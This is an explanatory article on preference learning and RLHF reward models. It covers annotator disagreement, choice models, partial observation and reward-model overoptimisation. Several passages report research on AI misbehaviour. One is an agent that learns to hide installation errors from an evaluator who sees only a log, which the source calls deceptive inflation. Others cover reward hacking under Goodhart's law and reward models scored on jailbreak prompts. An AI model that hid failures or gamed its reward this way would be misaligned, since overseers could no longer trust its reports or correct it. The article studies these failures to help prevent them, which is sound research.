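| What C is | Ranking of the 60% | Ranking of the 40% | Average share won by A | by B | by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worse version of B | A, B, C | B, C, A | 60% | 70% | 20% |
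| A worse version of A | A, C, B | B, A, C | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Each person's opinion of A and B is the same in both rows, but the reward model ranks B first in the first row and A first in the second. B is the answer that poorer students need, but it wins in the first row only because the comparisons include a weaker copy of B, which it beats. The votes still contain no information about how much those students care.

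This also gives people a reason to lie. If the majority in the first row pretended to rank C above B, B's average share would drop to 40 per cent, and A would come first with 60 per cent.

Hidden context sometimes comes from the developer's own instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half the labels show which response was more helpful and half show which was less harmful, but an ordinary reward model doesn't receive the criterion behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

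| Reward model | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Correct choices of the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a distribution of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, a distribution of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

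The last two rows come from a model that predicts a probability distribution of scores for each response. A helpful but harmful answer gets a wide distribution, because the two sets of labels disagree about it. Judging each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution penalises such answers, and this roughly halved the failures compared with an ordinary reward model. Predicting a distribution without using its low end made failures more common.

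### What a 50–50 split can mean

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that it can be impossible to find hidden groups in the data if each person makes only one choice between two responses. Suppose half of all people like long answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length, no matter how many people are asked.

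Asking each person to choose among three responses can reveal differences in taste that pairwise comparisons can hide. Suppose one group gives a short, a medium and a long answer scores of −2, 0 and 2, a second group of equal size gives the reverse, and people choose each answer with a probability proportional to e^score. The short and long answers then get 44 per cent of the choices each and the medium one 12 per cent, whereas people who didn't care would choose each a third of the time. These choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which reveals the two groups. Drawing on earlier work in econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices among three can identify the whole distribution of tastes, provided that the responses vary enough and each person's score is a weighted sum of known features.

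Another solution is to ask the same people again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider three explanations for an even split. Everyone may be choosing at random, two camps may hold fixed and opposite views, or everyone may think the responses are equal but have to pick one. Two different people disagree half the time in all three cases. But members of a camp always repeat their own answer, while people in the other two cases contradict themselves half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

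lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

which is 1 for the two camps and 0 in the other cases. To tell random choices from hidden ties, the developer also has to let people answer that they have no preference.

In the figures above, people contradicted themselves 32 per cent of the time and disagreed with others 37 per cent of the time, which would put lasting disagreement at only about 0.1. But the figures come from different tasks and count ties differently, so this estimate is not conclusive. A proper estimate needs both rates for the same pairs, from people who have forgotten their first answers, since someone who remembers an answer and repeats it will seem to have a more settled view than they do.

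*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can bring substantial improvements, but reliably learning the policy with the highest average reward requires full feedback from each type of user.

### Finer distinctions expose more conflict

The amount of conflict a reward model faces also depends on how well it can tell responses apart. Two responses get the same score if they have the same embedding, the list of numbers from which the model computes its score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that a reward model's loss, beyond the minimum that unpredictable choices make unavoidable, splits exactly into two parts:

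excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost is the error that remains after fitting scores to people's preferences among the responses the model can tell apart.

Their example has three responses whose two-to-one majorities form a cycle. If the embedding can't distinguish the first response from the third, their opposite results against the second cancel out, leaving only even splits, which equal scores fit perfectly. The excess loss is 0.057 for each pair, all of it embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the best scores are still equal and the excess loss is the same, but all of it is agreement cost.

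Dong and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues. Larger embeddings reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. They conclude that an embedding can be too rich as well as too simple.

That conclusion is less certain than the formula. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, a model with a richer embedding could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well as before. If the total rises, the cause must lie in how the scores are fitted. The formula does show that a low agreement cost can be misleading, because the reward model may simply not represent what people disagree about.

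### Does the noise average out?

Rater errors tend to cancel out when enough people answer, provided the errors are independent. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better response, the majority of five raters is right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models. Under mild conditions, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks responses by their average value if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response.

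Errors that tend in the same direction don't cancel out. If a confident tone leads 60 per cent of raters to choose the wrong answer, the majority of 101 raters will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

In PluriHarms, averaging scores across annotators removed the effect of wording for one pair of prompts but not for another. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22 per cent of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. For the two reactor prompts, 24 per cent of annotators did so, and the averages were 80 and 65.

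Even errors that average out to zero can mislead a reward model if they are larger for some responses than for others. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, most responses had a fixed value between 0 and 0.8. The rest had higher average values, but each was worth either nothing or twice its average, with equal probability. A response worth 0.9 on average wins only about half its comparisons, while one with a fixed value of 0.7 wins about 80 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks the response with the lower average value higher.

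Developers could try removing unreliable annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent ones from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the less consistent annotators seem to be more permissive.

This result calls for caution, partly because the verdicts came from simulated panels of five people, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half also changed some verdicts (11 prompts, against 17 for the more consistent half). Nothing in the data shows that the stricter verdicts were correct. The measure of inconsistency is also indirect, because it compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. An annotator who separates harmless questions about privacy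 from dangerous ones can therefore count as inconsistent, and will also give lower scores on average than someone who condemns them all.

Developers can't easily identify inconsistent annotators in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting these annotators would produce a better reward model.

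## What if people do not choose as the model assumes?

A training program infers what a person values from the person's choices, using a choice model, which is an assumption about how values produce choices. The usual choice model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward in each clip or response. If people choose in some other way, the reward model learns something other than their values, even if they answer consistently, agree with one another and never tire.

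More answers alone don't reveal whether someone is choosing by mistake. Someone who always picks A over B may value A more, or may value B more and misread the question every time. Both explanations fit the same data, so telling them apart requires an assumption or some other kind of evidence.

### Judging the decision instead of the reward

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes until it reaches a door, and two clips begin with the robot five steps from the door. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. It loses 2 points in each, so a choice model that adds up the reward in each clip predicts that people will pick the two clips equally often. But nearly everybody would pick the clip in which the robot approaches the door.

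Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They call the sum of the rewards in a clip its partial return, so the usual choice model is

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(partial return of clip 1 − partial return of clip 2)

where logistic is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. Their alternative uses regret, which measures how much the agent's decisions reduced the return it could have achieved. When nothing is left to chance,

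regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the highest return the agent can still get from a given state. Lower regret is better, so the new choice model is

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Five steps from the door, V is −5. The robot that approaches ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The robot that retreats ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people choose the approaching robot 98 per cent of the time.

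The worse clip can also have the higher partial return. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car scrapes the wall and escapes. Only the car that escapes loses points during its clip, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return.

If the environment is deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, V(end) is zero and the two choice models make the same predictions. The choice between them therefore matters most for short clips, like those Christiano and colleagues used, and for single replies in a longer conversation.

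When outcomes do depend on chance, someone who judges by regret compares each action with the best one available, averaging over what might happen next, so luck doesn't affect their judgment. Suppose an agent can do nothing, for 0 points, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. Someone judging by regret prefers the gamble, whether it was won or lost, but would prefer doing nothing if the prize were only 9. If people make no errors, choices based on regret therefore show which risks are worth taking, while choices between outcomes can't. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in a field they don't know.

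### A test with a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game about driving a van. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

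| Choice model | Average loss on choices not used for fitting |
|---|---|
| A 50 per cent prediction every time | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A model that gave each actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent would have a loss of 0.57, and one that gave about 54 per cent would have a loss of 0.62. The regret model described people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same small gap in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

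The choice model also affected the rewards that the researchers learned from these answers. Both models led to near-optimal driving with large sets of answers, but the regret model did so more often with small sets. The partial return model had produced policies worse than driving at random until the researchers added a second batch of clips chosen to improve its performance.

The experiment used one simple game, and the participants had learned its point values beforehand. It could therefore test how people turn known values into choices, but people who rate chatbot answers have no such list of points in mind.

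### When the learned number isn't a reward

If people judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the reward model learns an advantage for each step instead of a reward. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus that of the best available action, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse one has a negative value. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when a developer trains a policy on these advantages as if they were rewards.

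If the reward model learns the advantage exactly, the mistake does no harm. A policy that always takes the best action gets a total of 0, and no policy can do better. Training may even be faster, because the score for each action shows immediately whether it was the best one.

But real reward models make errors, and an undetected constant added to every step's score can change which policy is best, as it did in the corridor. Suppose every score for the robot near the door is 1.5 too high. A step towards the door then scores 1.5 instead of 0, and a step away scores −0.5 instead of −2. By stepping back and forth, the robot gains 1 point every two steps, so it never goes through the door. If the scores are too low, an agent may instead end a task too early.

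Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, with computer-generated choices that followed the regret model. They compared two methods, using the learned advantage as a reward and taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict the better method from whether the agent could gain points by looping and whether the task was supposed to end. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

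The same idea suggests another way to interpret chatbot training. Developers usually score each reply separately, even in a long conversation. This ignores the later benefits of a reply, such as a clarifying question, if the score is an ordinary reward, but an advantage already includes those benefits, so choosing the highest-scoring reply makes sense. Knox and colleagues think this may help explain why the standard method works so well. Their interpretation requires raters to consider where the conversation is heading, and the grid-world experiments don't show whether raters do this.

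### Equal value or a hidden difference?

Raters can also miss the difference that matters. Suppose they compare two computer programs that look equally good, but one has a security flaw that takes an hour to find. If nobody finds it, the raters may split evenly, and the reward model will give both programs the same score.

Xing describes such choices with the formula

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

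Value here means the judgement a person would reach after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. The default covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order of the responses or an attractive layout. When the default is 0 and attention is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

If raters split evenly, the two programs may be equally valuable, which Xing calls "hard because close", or attention may be near zero, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". The choices alone don't show which. Other splits are just as ambiguous. If 60 per cent of people choose A, the log odds are 0.4, and any of these explanations fits:

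| Value of A − value of B | Attention | Default | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | A is slightly better |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | A is much better, but few people notice |
| −1 | 1 | 1.4 | B is better, but A has a more attractive layout |

Xing proves with one subtraction that this always happens. For any values and any level of attention, the model reproduces the choices exactly if the default for each pair equals the log odds minus attention times the difference in value. A larger network or more choices of the same kind can't solve this. If the developer can rule out defaults, the majority's choice shows which response is better, but not by how much.

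Even a model that fits people's choices well can have misleading scores. If attention is the same for every pair and each response in a familiar format gets the same fixed bonus, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but its scores include the bonus. If attention varies from pair to pair, the model may not fit, and it can rank the best response second, as in the earlier example with A, B and C.

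### Why half the attention needs four times the answers

Even with no default and a known level of attention, inattention is expensive. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two responses is better and will accept a probability α of getting it wrong. Xing proves that the number of answers must be at least

4 × (1 − 2α)² / (attention² × difference in value²)

For a difference of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, this is 324 answers when attention is 0.1 and 1,296 when it is 0.05. People pick the better response 52.5 per cent of the time in the first case and about 51.2 per cent in the second, so halving attention halves the margin above 50 per cent that the developer has to detect. Halving the random error in a percentage takes four times as many answers. If attention is zero, no number of answers is enough.

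How people choose affects which pairs developers should ask about. Under the standard model, the most informative pair to ask about again is one on which people split evenly. But if they split evenly because they can't see the difference, another answer is almost pure noise, and a program that seeks out uncertain pairs may spend much of the labeling budget on such pairs.

### Seeing only part of what happened

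Even a careful rater can be wrong when evidence is missing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes appeared to be holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and evaluators approved.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. Installing a driver earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but it then loses a further *r* points if the installation fails, because the user would want to know about the failure.

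A log that mentions only the driver has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or CUDA may have failed and the agent hidden the error, for a total of −4 − *r*. If the evaluator believes the second explanation with probability p, the log seems to be worth

1 − p(5 + *r*)

A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, so hiding it looks better to the evaluator whenever *p*, the probability they assign to a hidden failure, is below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* at 5, the threshold is 50 per cent. An evaluator who puts *p* at 20 per cent values the log with the failure hidden at −1, although a hidden failure is really worth −9. Training then teaches the agent to suppress errors, even though the evaluator answers honestly and follows the Bradley–Terry formula for what they believe happened.

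An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can install another package, NumPy, and a successful installation produces no message. The agent can prove its success with a long log, but the user dislikes reading it. Let success be worth 5 points, failure −1 and the long log −1, with a 90 per cent chance of success. The best policy is to install NumPy without the log. If the evaluator thinks silence means success less than 70 per cent of the time, training favours the long log. If the evaluator is more trusting than that, training favours not installing NumPy, because doing nothing produces the same silence without the risk of a visible failure.

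Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. They call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if training on unlimited comparisons favours a policy other than the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these two behaviours. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive, and it also applies to direct preference optimisation.

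### What the right choice model still leaves open

Even unlimited answers and a correct choice model don't always determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that when people compare whole runs and follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, their comparisons determine the total reward for each run, up to a constant, but not how that total divides among the steps. For example, adding 3 points when the corridor robot reaches the bend and subtracting them when it leaves wouldn't change the total for any completed trip, so the best policy would stay the same. Comparing clips of every length, including single steps, would determine how the points divide.

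The comparisons also contain no information about situations that can't arise during training. If the training building has no stairs, people never judge a fall down stairs, so the penalty for one depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Choices based on regret narrow down the reward less, because regret depends only on the average result of each action. Suppose an action leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 average 5, as do rewards of 6 and 4, so both pairs produce the same regret. In a new building where the good outcome happens nine times out of ten, the action is worth 9 with the first pair and 5.8 with the second. If the alternative is worth 7, the developer can't tell which action is best. Skalse and colleagues prove that with any data computed from the expected returns of actions, including regret, the learned reward can be almost arbitrary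 wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

Partial observation can leave the best policy unknown even in the original environment. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Even if the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, they can learn only an average of the values of these two successes from the choices. A reward that gives a much higher value to the success with suppressed errors can fit the choices, as long as it gives the other success a lower value to compensate. In the NumPy example, however, Lang and colleagues show that the choices and beliefs together determine the total reward for every run, up to a constant.

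### Timing the answers

Since choices alone are ambiguous, several researchers have proposed recording how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. A larger difference in value makes evidence accumulate faster, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version that becomes the Bradley–Terry model when the times are ignored. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses times to estimate the average preference of people who differ, which could help when a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with much more at stake.

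There is some evidence that response times are informative. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that they helped predict people's choices between earlier and later rewards. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits). The response time contained more, but still only 0.035 bits, so a developer would need many timed answers.

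Xing suggests that response times could help separate a near-tie from a large difference that people fail to notice, but this is doubtful. In the drift-diffusion model, a difference that nobody notices doesn't speed up the choice, so the choice should take as long as it would in a real tie. A rater who overlooks a security flaw and likes the layout may even answer at once. Unlike the tilted bars, the flaw isn't in plain view. With chatbot answers, the response time also includes reading, so a long time could be mistaken for a sign of a near-tie.

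### Giving evaluators more to go on

A more direct solution is to help people see the difference. Xing's formula implies that doubling attention is worth as much as collecting four times as many answers. If spending twice as long on each comparison doubled attention, a developer could learn the same amount in half the total time. We don't yet know whether extra time has this effect. Xing leaves experiments on time, access to information and help from AI to future work.

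When evaluators can't see everything, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial evidence with a few expensive ones based on the full record. Evaluators could also question the AI about what it did, but this requires a reliable way to find out what information the AI has.

Another option is to model what the evaluator believes. If an evaluator approves of the robot hand because it seems to hold the ball, that is good evidence that holding the ball is desirable. Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw, instead of to what happened. Lang and colleagues tried a version of this on their two software examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly.

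| Task | Evaluator's belief about a log with no message | Ordinary training | Training with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Tries to install, with errors visible | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% that it installed quietly | Doesn't install | Installs quietly (best) |
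| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% that it installed quietly | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly (best) |

The belief model fixed three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because the choices were still consistent with more than one reward. They also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

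We have no list of a real evaluator's beliefs, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of broader features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and suggest using large AI models to represent them. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

### Training people to fit the formula

Developers can also keep the choice model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They showed some people the partial return of each clip and others its regret, without telling them to use it. Each group's choices fitted the corresponding model better than the choices of people who saw neither number, and the learned rewards usually improved too. But this isn't a practical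 method, because calculating either number requires the reward the developer is trying to learn.

A more practical approach was to teach people to work out partial return or regret themselves, with ten people in each group. Their choices again moved towards the model they were taught. The rewards learned from those choices were better after training in regret but comparatively poor after training in partial return, even though people followed the partial return model more closely than before.

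The researchers then taught people with the delivery game and tested them on a new game about a spaceship. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret had no significant effect. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a new game had tired them. In these experiments, partial return was therefore easier to teach than regret, but it helped less with learning a reward.

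It is easier to change only the question. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used wording designed to encourage people to choose as one of the models assumes. This had significant effects only for some models in some settings. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed these would train an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should follow. A developer who treats such answers as personal preferences is using the wrong choice model, even if people understood the question perfectly.

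## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned reward?

Every reward model makes errors, because its data are limited, its raters miss things, or people's preferences don't fit a single score. An error that affects one response in a thousand hardly matters if a developer only uses the model to rank typical responses. It can matter more when a policy is optimised against the model, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly only because of the error.

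At first the policy usually improves. Later, its true quality can level off or fall while its score from the reward model keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. On those responses, the score may depend mostly on surface features that accompanied quality in the training data, such as length or a confident tone.

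### Picking the best of many responses

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds independent error with the same distribution. Among 100 responses, the highest score averages about 3.5. Quality and error each contribute half of that on average, so the chosen response has an average true quality of about 1.8. With a perfect reward model, it would average 2.5.

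With errors like these, extra selection improves quality less than expected but never reduces it. Quality falls only if some large errors are concentrated in a particular kind of response. Suppose instead that the reward model scores ordinary responses perfectly, but one response in 1,000 is of an odd kind that has a true value of −2 and receives a score of 5.

| Responses to choose from | Random errors: score | Random errors: true quality | Rare flaw: score | Rare flaw: true quality |
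|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

With up to 100 responses, the reward model with the rare flaw does better than the one with random errors. With 1,000, an odd response appears 63 per cent of the time and nearly always gets the highest score. A developer who checked the reward model on 100 typical responses would miss the flaw nine times out of ten.

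### How quality rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large one.

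True quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain in quality:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality would rise without overoptimisation, and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and its predictions held for up to 60,000.

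They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to random error, and the eventual fall to responses unlike those in the training data. This matches the difference between the two reward models in the table above. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

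Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people in their experiments, so their curves leave out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. Differences that annotators miss would add to the problem, and a policy could exploit them without lowering the measured quality.

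### How much does more data help?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The gain in quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the KL budget, meaning how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and M is the number of comparisons.

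The reasoning treats alignment as choosing among responses whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply:

- A policy within the KL budget can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K).
- M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even someone who knew the exact quality of all 2M could gain only about σ√(2 ln(2M)) by picking the best, because the maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly.

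The full bound combines these limits:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The fraction p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, since comparing two poems provides little information about tax advice. Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and policies that reach the same order of growth, so no analysis could replace the square root of the logarithm with a slower-growing function. The result holds both when every label is correct and when people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

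To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and all 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, selected among them at different strengths, and recorded the highest true quality reached with each reward model.

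A curve based on √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in that peak when the labels were error-free, and about 95 to 96 per cent when they were noisy. A curve proportional to M explained at most 57 per cent for the smallest reward model. The data establish that returns diminish steeply, but they don't always distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest reward model, the two fitted about equally well with error-free labels (99.2 and 99.0 per cent), and ln M fitted slightly better with noisy ones. For the larger reward models with error-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better.

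If data are the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by

√(ln 300,000 / ln 3,000) = √(12.6 / 8.0) ≈ 1.25

A hundred times as much data therefore adds about a quarter to the improvement, and another hundredfold increase would add about 17 per cent. These figures are calculated from the simplified formula, not measured. The formula omits a constant that the fitted curves include, and the increase would be larger if p were small.

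The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation without raising the ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons, a budget above about 13 would not raise the ceiling even if every response were relevant to every prompt. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is only a guide to how the budget should change.

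The experiments were limited because they used no human labels and selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one. They tested the effect of varying the amount of data much more directly than the trade-off between data and KL budget. True quality didn't follow an exact bell curve in the four prompts the researchers examined, although the formula still fitted.

### Why a low average error isn't enough

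Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on a test set. Suppose a model is exactly right except that it overrates one kind of response by 10 points, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 of the test responses. Its average error is 0.001 points. But if the overrated kind scores 10 and all other responses score 0, a policy that maximises the score will produce only the overrated kind.

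The usual KL penalty may not prevent this. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of an overrated response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. After rescaling, overrated responses that made up one in 10,000 outputs before optimisation make up 69 per cent. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, examines how a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to a bad policy.

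Some errors in the learned reward are harmless, and a few are helpful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a simplified policy changes during training. Underrating a poor response is usually harmless because training would make it rarer anyway. An error on a very rare response also has little effect, because training adjusts each response's probability in proportion to its current value. But the longer training continues, the rarer the response must be for this guarantee to hold, so it doesn't protect against the kind of flaw in the example above if training runs long enough.

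Underrating a mediocre response can speed up learning. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a more common one was worth 0.8 and the rest were worth −1. With these correct rewards, the policy first settled on the mediocre response for a long time. When the researchers changed that response's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one. They saw something similar when training a language model to satisfy two constraints at once. Giving half the reward for satisfying either constraint could lead the model to learn only the easy one, if it already satisfied that one much more often than the other.

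The effect of an error therefore depends on the policy and the training method as well as the reward model, so no single accuracy figure can measure it.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy's expected return while lowering the true expected return. If the proxy is unhackable, raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return.

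Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. Leaving out the kitchen can then turn one of the owner's preferences into a tie, or a tie into a preference, but it can't reverse a preference.

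That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, one day in ten, and another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives them 0.1 and 0 points, while the owner values them at 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. They prove that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same holds if only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones are allowed. With a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but this guarantee doesn't extend to language models, whose probabilities can vary continuously.

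The theorem covers Markov rewards in finite environments. Its standard is very strict, because a proxy is hackable if it reverses the ranking of just one pair of policies, even if training would never encounter either. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before release.

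*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the resulting policy is worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy the developer started with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, reward hacking in this sense can be avoided, because the best policy for a reward corrected with feedback is never worse than the reference policy.

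### Long answers, needless refusals and flattery

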